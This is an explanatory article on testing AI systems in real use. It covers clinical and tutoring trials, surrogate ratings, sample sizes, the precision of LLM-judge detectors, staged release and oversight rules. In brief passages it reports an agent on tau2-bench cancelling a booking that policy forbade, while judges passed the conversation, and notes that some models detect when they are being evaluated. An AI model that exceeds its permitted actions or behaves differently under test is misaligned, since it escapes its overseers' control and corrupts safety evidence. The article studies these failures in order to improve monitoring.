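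The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, five fewer per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, for a tool that costs about four cents per patient. The trial's results are compatible with a benefit that size or larger, and also with no benefit. Michigan Public described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This could mislead listeners, since slightly more patients had treatment failures in the group with the tool.

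The authors conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The senior author, Bilal Mateen, calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. His co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that get better on their own, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. In the paper, the authors add that Penda already audits its officers closely, which leaves less to improve, and that 14 days may be too short. A heart defect like the one Njeri found might not cause a treatment failure for months.

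They also call the tool safe, which goes further than the evidence. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group were hospitalised or died, which they acknowledge is too few to rule out a rare harm. Two authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

### How clinicians responded to the alerts

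The expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert messages from the trial and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time. Officers therefore did not fully follow much of the good advice.

The 2025 study suggests that coaching can change this. At first, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually, and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% during this period, compared with 4% (−3% to 11%) in the first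 month.

The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may have tested a weaker version of the programme. It also began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from months of alerts. In that study, the share of visits whose first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests that they had started avoiding common mistakes. Both problems would make the tool look less useful than it is.

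### When ratings can stand in for outcomes

The panel's ratings are a surrogate for what happened to the patients. Their appeal is obvious, since 2,000 rated visits gave a clear answer and more than 9,000 followed patients did not. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a trial can rely on a surrogate. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and

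$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate, treatment}) = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{surrogate})$$

In other words, among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. If two similar patients have equally well-rated treatment plans, knowing which patient's officer used AI shouldn't help predict which patient will recover.

This condition fails if the tool improves the notes more than the care. The panel rated only the notes, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. If an officer copied in "return if breathing worsens" but never said it to the mother, the rating would rise without making the baby any safer. Among patients with equally good ratings, those in the AI group would then do worse. The condition would also fail if the tool improved care in ways that the notes didn't show.

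The trial's other results don't show which of these happened. The groups didn't clearly differ in correct antibiotic use for fever, starting treatment for high blood pressure, or referring malnourished children. Better treatment plans should improve at least some of these, but the comparisons were small (the antibiotic one had only 315 patients). Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so some prescribing probably changed.

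One finding from 2025 conflicts with the physicians' ratings. Patients who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they want. If so, the conflict comes more from the outcome measure than from the ratings, and an evaluator who counted outside visits as failures would reward officers for handing out unnecessary antibiotics.

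The published results don't include a test of Prentice's condition. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 reviewed visits. But at a 2% failure rate, those visits would include only about 40 failures, which is too few for a convincing test.

Even perfect surrogates could produce a trial result like this one. Suppose the tool raises the share of good treatment plans from 70% to 80%, which is an odds ratio of about 1.7. Suppose also that treatment fails for 1.5% of patients with a good plan and 3% of the rest, whether or not the officer used AI. The overall failure rates are then

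$$\text{without the tool: } 0.70 \times 1.5\% + 0.30 \times 3.0\% = 1.95\%$$

$$\text{with the tool: } 0.80 \times 1.5\% + 0.20 \times 3.0\% = 1.80\%$$

A large improvement in ratings would prevent only 1.5 failures per 1,000 patients, far too few for this trial to detect. The trial therefore doesn't show that expert ratings are worthless. But a reader can't use the ratings alone to work out how much patients benefit.

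A surrogate that works for one model may also fail for another. If model A mostly improves care and model B mostly improves the wording of the notes, a panel could rate them equally even though A is much better for patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists. At the 5% significance level, comparing failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ takes about this many patients per group:

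$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this formula gives about 10,800 patients. Because it divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients.

Cluster randomisation further raises the number of patients needed, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinician sees $m$ patients, and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many patients. Officers in the Penda trial saw an average of 91 patients each, so a correlation of 0.01 would give a multiplier of 1.9. The effective number of judges on a panel depends on the same expression.

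| Failure rates to tell apart | Patients per group, no clustering | Patients per group, 91 per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% and 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,500 |
| 2.0% and 1.9% | 300,000 | 570,000 |

The Penda trial had about 4,700 patients per group. Its designers planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic for a tool whose advice officers could ignore. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would have taken about 225 clinicians per group instead of about 50.

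Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. That figure seems to apply to events rarer than treatment failure. Hospitalisation or death affected 0.37% of control patients, and detecting a one-quarter drop in that rate would take about 118,000 patients in total, even without clustering.

The problem in the last row of the table usually applies to a "best model" claim, because two good models are likely to differ only slightly. If one model leads to a 2.0% failure rate and the other to 1.9%, comparing them takes 570,000 patients per group, which would require every visit to Penda for nearly three years. Giving each clinician more patients helps little. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients never provide more information than 100 independent patients would, so the trial would still need at least 3,000 clinicians per group, and Penda has slightly over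 100.

Both models would probably be obsolete before such a trial finished. The Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results came out about a year after the last patient enrolled. Anyone who claims that a model is best for primary care patients is therefore almost certainly relying on a surrogate measure, and a buyer should ask what evidence connects that measure to patients' health.

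A better design can reduce the number of patients needed. When both groups use AI through the same screen, clinicians needn't know which model wrote the advice. The evaluator can then randomise individual visits, which removes most of the clustering problem, although clinicians may still apply what they learn from one model when using the other. Studying patients with worse prospects also helps. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900 patients per group, far fewer than detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is the same relative improvement. But the result would apply to high-risk patients, and a different model could be better for everyone else.

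### Work with frequent outcomes

Websites can measure outcomes far more easily. In an A/B test, the site randomly shows visitors one of two versions and counts what they do. Detecting a rise in purchases from 5.0% to 5.1% takes about 750,000 visitors per version, and a large online shop could get that many in days.

In *Prefer synthetic traffic over LLM-as-a-judge*, the search consultant Turnbull (2026) writes that improvements in rated search results consistently fail to become A/B test wins, though he gives no figures. He thinks this happens because judges rate the results without the page around them. A bad first result does little harm in a grid of products but matters a lot on a phone that shows only one or two items at a time. He proposes having AI agents use the site like shoppers, as a better offline check but not a replacement for people. Even purchases are only an indirect measure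 of whether customers got what they needed.

Tutoring also produces frequent outcomes, because pupils regularly answer questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Pupils who got a question wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. The trial randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

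| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right, including the retry | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

In this trial, expert opinion and pupils' results broadly agree. Tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's messages unchanged, and pupils did at least as well with LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. The paper highlights a 5.5-point advantage on the next unit, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the advantage could be due to chance. Tutors edited messages most often for pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. Pupils never saw the drafts that tutors rejected, so the trial doesn't show how well the model would teach unsupervised.

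It also tested no other model. Google had compared an earlier version of LearnLM with other models separately, in *LearnLM* (2024). Experts who read the tutoring transcripts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the experts who had played the pupils showed little preference between LearnLM and two of those models.

The same split appeared in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Experts reading the transcripts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73% of match-ups, excluding ties, but educators playing pupils rated it level with ChatGPT-4o. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor. The experts may well be right about what helps pupils learn, but neither study measured learning, and the Gemini paper says randomised trials are still needed.

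*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compares expert rankings with learning. Its 2,383 participants took a test in the style of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test. AI tutoring raised scores by 6.2 points more than the videos did. Its average gain was 0.6 points below that of human tutoring, with a 90% interval from 2.2 points below to 1.0 above.

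In a separate part of the study, 51 expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems. They clearly preferred some models to others, with Anthropic's near the top. But some models they ranked low still produced gains that the study counts as equivalent to a human tutor's. The study treats gains as equivalent if they differ by no more than 4.1 points, which is two-thirds of what AI tutoring added, so two models that both count as equivalent to a human tutor could still differ noticeably.

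Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed explains part of the mismatch. In the maths sessions, faster replies went with more messages from students, more messages went with more correct practice, and more correct practice went with larger gains. GPT-5.4 mini replied in about 2 seconds and GPT-5.5 Pro in 31. An expert reading a lesson plan can't see how quickly the model replies. If speed does help students learn, two models with equally good plans can produce different results, which violates Prentice's condition. The evidence is only correlational, and the pattern didn't appear in the verbal sessions.

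Each AI tutor taught only about 170 sessions, too few for the study to rank the tutors precisely by how much their students learned. A larger study could do this. Based on the spread of scores in *StudentBench*, it would need about 1,050 students per tutor to detect a two-point difference between two tutors. A company could run that study before either model was out of date.

Longer trials have so far tested one model at a time. Google's LearnLM team, in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), randomised 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classrooms. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, note that the analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 enrolled pupils, so missing pupils could have affected the result.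 Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week follow-up with 1,525 pupils that uses a separate test to measure learning. *StudentBench* tested people straight after an hour's lesson, and a tutor who produces quick gains may not be the one whose students remember the most a few months later.

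## Validating safety-relevant models in the field

A model can have an excellent average score and still be dangerous, because serious harm is usually too rare to affect the average much. Suppose a health chatbot's answers score 80% on average, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and scores zero. If an update makes dangerous answers ten times as common, it adds 900 of them per million answers, but the average falls by only 0.07 points, which no benchmark of a few hundred questions could detect.

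Evaluators therefore have to look for rare harm directly. They usually do this with an automatic detector, often an LLM judge, that flags suspicious cases for people to check. The chatbot and the detector are both safety-relevant models, because the chatbot's errors can harm people and the detector can miss that harm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 95% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases:

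| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

**Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 95%. **Precision** is the share of flags that are right, here 95 out of 5,090, or 1.9%. Precision depends on how common harm is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harm rate} \times \text{recall}}{\text{harm rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{harm rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

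Raising recall to 100% would barely change the result. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A vendor who tested the same detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases could truthfully report a precision of 95%, so a buyer should ask what share of the test cases were harmful.

Harm can be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, only about one in 530 of the detector's flags would be correct. Small error rates can also distort estimates of how common the problem is. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half the flags would be false, so counting flags would give roughly twice the true rate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods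 improve.

### When a review finds no failures

Experts who read 300 random answers and find nothing dangerous have learned less than it may seem. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of finding no failures in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean review:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

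After 300 clean answers, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean answers, and ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000.

The rule assumes that the answers are a random sample and that the reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to $6/n$. An LLM judge can check 30,000 answers cheaply, but a permissive one, like the medical judges that passed replies a clinician rejected, can find no failures even when there are some.

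### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. The company uses 21 LLM evaluators, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress, stating a false fact or breaking off mid-reply. The evaluators run after the conversation and help the company decide what to fix. A separate system sends teachers alerts in real time.

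When a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months, it failed to confirm 94% of them. The team then made three changes:

- For most evaluators, the same judge grades a case up to five times, and the evaluator flags the case only if every run fails it.
- Each evaluator uses whichever judge model suits its task best.
- Many of the rubrics now tell the judge to pass anything that is debatable or minor.

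On 2,482 synthetic test cases, these changes cut flags from 4,002 to 88. Confirmed failures among those flagged rose from 24 to 43, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

An analyst now reads about two flags to find a real problem, down from 167. The exact improvement is uncertain because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the original flags but checked all 88 new ones by hand. The cases were the same both times, so the extra confirmed failures are problems that either the old evaluators missed or the first audit wrongly dismissed. The team also tuned the evaluators on these cases, so precision could be lower on new ones.

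Thirty of the 43 confirmed failures were replies that broke off or were badly formed, which had little to do with student safety. The 49% is therefore an average over very different evaluators and gives little idea of how often a student-safety flag is right.

The team wrote 570 synthetic examples of severe failures to check that the softer evaluators still caught serious problems. Every evaluator caught all of its own examples, but some had only 12. The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate extends down to 74% for an evaluator with 12 examples, and to 95% for the student-safety evaluator, which had 79.

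Recall on real failures would remain unknown even with many more of these examples, because the team kept only obvious violations. For most evaluators, it also dropped any example on which LLM judges and people disagreed, which removed the failures that LLM judges tend to miss. The student-safety examples avoided this problem because people wrote them by hand and the team didn't filter them by model agreement.

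Requiring every run to fail a case could also hide less obvious failures. If a judge recognises such a failure in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, all five runs will recognise it only 33% of the time. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss is probably smaller, but the severe examples can't show by how much. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the rule would be inappropriate for moderating live conversations and that the 100% catch rate isn't an estimate of recall. Estimating recall would require experts to review a random sample of the cases that no evaluator flagged.

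### Judges that passed forbidden actions

The judges at MagicSchool flagged too much, but a judge can also be far too lenient. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change airline bookings or shop orders. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a booking at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it to. The conversation was smooth and polite, and the LLM judge passed it.

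Im's study included 2,160 of these conversations. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's answer key only 56% of the time. It passed 92% of the conversations that the answer key marked as failures.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdicts. The agent made the wrong decision about changing data in 53 of them. In 11 of these it made a forbidden change, and in most of the others it either failed to make a necessary change or made the wrong one.

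| Evaluator | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | All wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, with or without the policy | 0 or 1 | 6 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's answer key | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The simple rule uses no AI. It fails a conversation if the agent changed data when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for a change.

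The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but Im's definition guaranteed that result. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the people labelled the decision wrong and the task called for no change, and the rule flags every change in such a task. Across all 53 wrong decisions, the rule caught fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it can't tell whether a necessary change had the right contents. But it also failed far fewer correct conversations than Sol did.

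The judges' misses are still a serious problem. A company that relied on GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts would have missed almost all of these 11 violations. The counts don't show how often judges would miss forbidden changes in general, because Im deliberately included many conversations on which the evaluators disagreed.

A live service doesn't have an answer key that lists which tasks call for a change. Im suggests specifying this for each type of request. That works for a request to see an account balance, which should never change anything. It doesn't work for cancellations, because the airline allows them on some tickets and forbids them on others. The company would need a program that checks conditions such as the fare type and the time since booking. The program should run before the agent acts, and the company can use an LLM judge for conditions that require reading text.

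Giving a judge the written policy does not replace this check. The policy made no clear difference to GPT-4.1-mini, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol mark most of the correct conversations as failures. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that safety judges changed some verdicts when researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of four judges to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another. An evaluator should therefore test a judge with the exact policy text it will use.

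Safeguards need testing too. Im had another LLM check each change before the agent could make it, but this didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one shop conversation, the checker rejected a legitimate change five times because the summary it received had cut off the order's status.

### From silent running to full release

Offline tests leave out much of what happens in real use. Laboratory results are also harder to apply there when a model suspects it is being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models have detected evaluations. An organisation can introduce a model in stages, so that an undiscovered flaw affects few people at first.

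The table shows one way to do this. The limits in it are examples, and the right ones depend on how bad the harm could be and how much good the model does.

| Stage | Purpose | Main measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | Find errors on live cases before anyone acts on them | Dangerous outputs that experts confirm | Don't proceed until 3,000 random cases in a row contain no dangerous output |
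| Supervised pilot | Learn how practitioners use the model while an expert checks its output | Dangerous outputs, and the share that supervisors catch | Pause if one gets past the supervisor |
| Staged or randomised release | Find out whether harm rises as more people use the model | Harmful events in each group | Pause when events reach a number set in advance |
| Expert review of samples | Estimate how much harm the detector misses | Harmful cases among flagged and unflagged ones | Pause if the estimate's upper limit exceeds what the organisation can accept |
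| Incident reporting | Discover harms that nobody expected | Reports by severity, and the number of uses | Pause after a credible report of death or serious injury, until someone has investigated |
| Retesting after each update | Check whether earlier evidence still applies | Old and new versions on the same cases | Keep the old version if the new one fails a critical case |

**Silent deployment** means running the model on live cases without showing its output to anyone handling those cases. Penda Health did something similar in 2025, when its software recorded alerts for some clinical officers without displaying them. A silent run can reveal problems such as missing data or unusual patients. But it can't show how clinicians would respond to the advice, and if the model recommends a test that nobody orders, the evaluator never learns what it would have found. The method is also less useful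 for chatbots, because a person's next message depends on the previous reply.

In a **supervised pilot**, such as the LearnLM tutoring trial, people use the model while someone qualified checks its output. Any corrections are useful data, but good results may depend on the supervisor. If 1 suggestion in 500 is dangerous and the supervisor catches 90% of these, 1 in 5,000 gets through, and removing the supervisor would increase that tenfold. Supervisors may also become less careful after weeks of good suggestions, so it helps to plant a few errors and count how many they catch.

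In 2022, an international group of experts published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI systems. Researchers who follow it describe who used the system, how people used its advice, what errors occurred and whether anyone was harmed. The guideline doesn't set a standard that the system must meet, so a study can follow it fully and still find that the system isn't safe.

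A staged release gives the model to a small share of users first. Suppose harmful events normally occur in 1 case in 1,000, and the first stage covers 5,000 cases. The team expects about five events and decides beforehand to pause if it sees ten. If the model doesn't change the rate, the chance of an unnecessary pause is only 3%. If the model triples the rate, the chance of a pause is 93%. If it only doubles the rate, the chance is 54%, so an increase of that size or smaller could easily go unnoticed until a later stage.

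Choosing at random who gets the model first adds a comparison group, which helps separate harm caused by the model from harm that would have happened anyway. The organisation may need to randomise practitioners instead of individual cases, as in the Kenyan trial.

**Expert review** has to include cases that the detector didn't flag. In the first example, the detector left 94,910 cases unflagged. Suppose experts read 1,000 of these at random and find no harm. By the $3/n$ rule, there could be up to about 285 harmful cases among the unflagged ones. The detector found 95, so on this evidence its recall could be as low as 25%, even though its true recall is 95%. To show that recall is at least 90%, experts would have to read about 27,000 unflagged cases and find no harm in any of them.

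Reviewers can find more of the harm that the detector missed by reading extra cases where it is more likely, such as those that users complained about or that the detector almost flagged. When they estimate the total missed harm, they must give each of these cases less weight because they sampled them at a higher rate. They also need a random sample of the remaining cases, or they will learn nothing about harm that gives no warning signs.

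Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody designed a test for. MagicSchool relies on user feedback to find kinds of failure that its synthetic cases don't cover. But people report only harm they notice and connect to the model. A patient who follows bad advice and ends up at another hospital may never appear in the records, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

Retesting has to cover the judge as well as the product. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day because a vendor had upgraded the judge model, and the team had to investigate to find the cause. An evaluator can detect such a change by keeping a few hundred old answers with expert labels and having the judge regrade them regularly. The stored answers never change, so a sharp shift in their scores must come from the judge or its settings.

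### Clinicians reviewing ChatGPT's mental health conversations

OpenAI carried out a large expert review of this kind in 2025, after updating GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new version and earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and estimated how the new version performed in real use.

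The table shows how much less often the new version's responses fell short of the desired behaviour. The automated figures are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

| Area | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Estimate from real use, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% less often | 89% less often | 65% less often |
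| Self-harm and suicide | 52% less often | 61% less often | 65% less often |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% less often | 94% less often | About 80% less often |

All three methods found an improvement, so the responses probably did get better. The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests, but they compared the new version with GPT-4o, not the previous GPT-5. The difference may be because the automated grader was too generous, or because GPT-4o was better than the previous GPT-5 in these conversations. OpenAI could find out which by having clinicians and the automated grader score the same responses from all three models.

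The clinicians' figures are also relative, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. A 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of responses to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%. Even the underlying rates wouldn't show how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use, because the conversations were deliberately difficult.

Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. If they called half the responses undesirable, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. With this much disagreement, a single clinician's approval is weak evidence that a response was safe.

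Some risks are visible only across a whole conversation. In a later article on ChatGPT, OpenAI says that signs of danger can be subtle and spread across many messages. An expert who sees only the last exchange might approve a reply that would seem dangerous to someone who had read the earlier messages.

The review measured whether clinicians approved of the responses, which is a surrogate for whether people in distress got help. OpenAI didn't report what happened to the users. Following up with them would be difficult and raise serious privacy questions, but without that data nobody can calculate how much harm the update prevented.

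OpenAI already ran standard safety tests for suicide and self-harm before each model release. With the update, it also added tests for emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies.

### Official guidance and monitoring duties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents on testing AI in use, but most are drafts or descriptions of the problem. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues concluded that best practices for monitoring AI after release were still at an early stage. They reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

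*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes NIST's most direct work on field testing, a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three kinds of test. One used fixed prompts. In another, people tried to break the application's rules, and in the third, they used it for a realistic task, such as planning a meal that suited their diet.

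The results depended heavily on the kind of test. NIST (2025) published example scores on a ten-point scale, where a higher score means more risk. A meal planner scored 6.3 with fixed prompts but 2.8 when people used it for their own purposes. A travel planner's score rose instead, from 0.7 to 2.4.

The field scores include users' opinions and some extra questions, so they aren't fully comparable with the fixed-prompt scores. But the pattern remains on the five questions that annotators answered for both tests, where the field scores are about 2.8 for the meal planner and 2.1 for the travel planner. The fixed prompts for the meal planner included awkward requests, such as hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease, and were probably harder than what most people asked.

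A NIST official told GovCIO Media & Research that ARIA isn't a certification programme. An organisation therefore can't look up whether a product has passed it. In August 2026, NIST released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), meant to help organisations design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building a customised assessment. The comment period ended on 6 October.

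NIST is also working on how to respond to AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses in some documents about AI.) The planned work includes collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and clarifying who is responsible when a developer, a deployer and a user are all involved.

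Medical devices face firmer rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes to an AI device, including how they will test each change. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. In September 2025, the agency also asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect when it gets worse. A general chatbot not marketed for medical purposes normally falls outside these rules, even if doctors use it every day.

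The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life. Providers must also report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them too and tell the provider about serious incidents. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU institutions have moved to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

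An organisation still needs its own stopping rules. The AI Act's incident-reporting deadlines, for example, start only after someone has noticed an incident and linked it to the system.

### Testing a claim that a model is dangerous

Claims that a model is dangerous need the same kind of evidence as claims that it is useful. AI models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, and researchers worry that the models could help novices learn laboratory skills that can be misused. But a high benchmark score doesn't show that a novice can use the model's answers to do laboratory work successfully.

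Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on a series of tasks in a real laboratory, and assessors who didn't know each participant's group judged the results.

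Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62).

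Hong and colleagues conclude that these models didn't substantially increase the number of novices who completed the work. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely, but its intervals include a doubling of the success rate. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

Opinions of AI again changed between the second and eighth weeks. People with access to it became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

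The result may also be out of date, because the trial ended in August 2025 and today's models are much more capable. The trial tested novices, so it can't show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training. A developer citing the trial as evidence that its latest model is safe would need to explain why the result still applies or repeat the study.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that studies comparing people's performance with and without AI increasingly influence how developers and governments handle the most advanced models, so decisions about releasing models may come to depend more on trials like this one. In November 2026, NIST published a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is accepting comments until 22 February.
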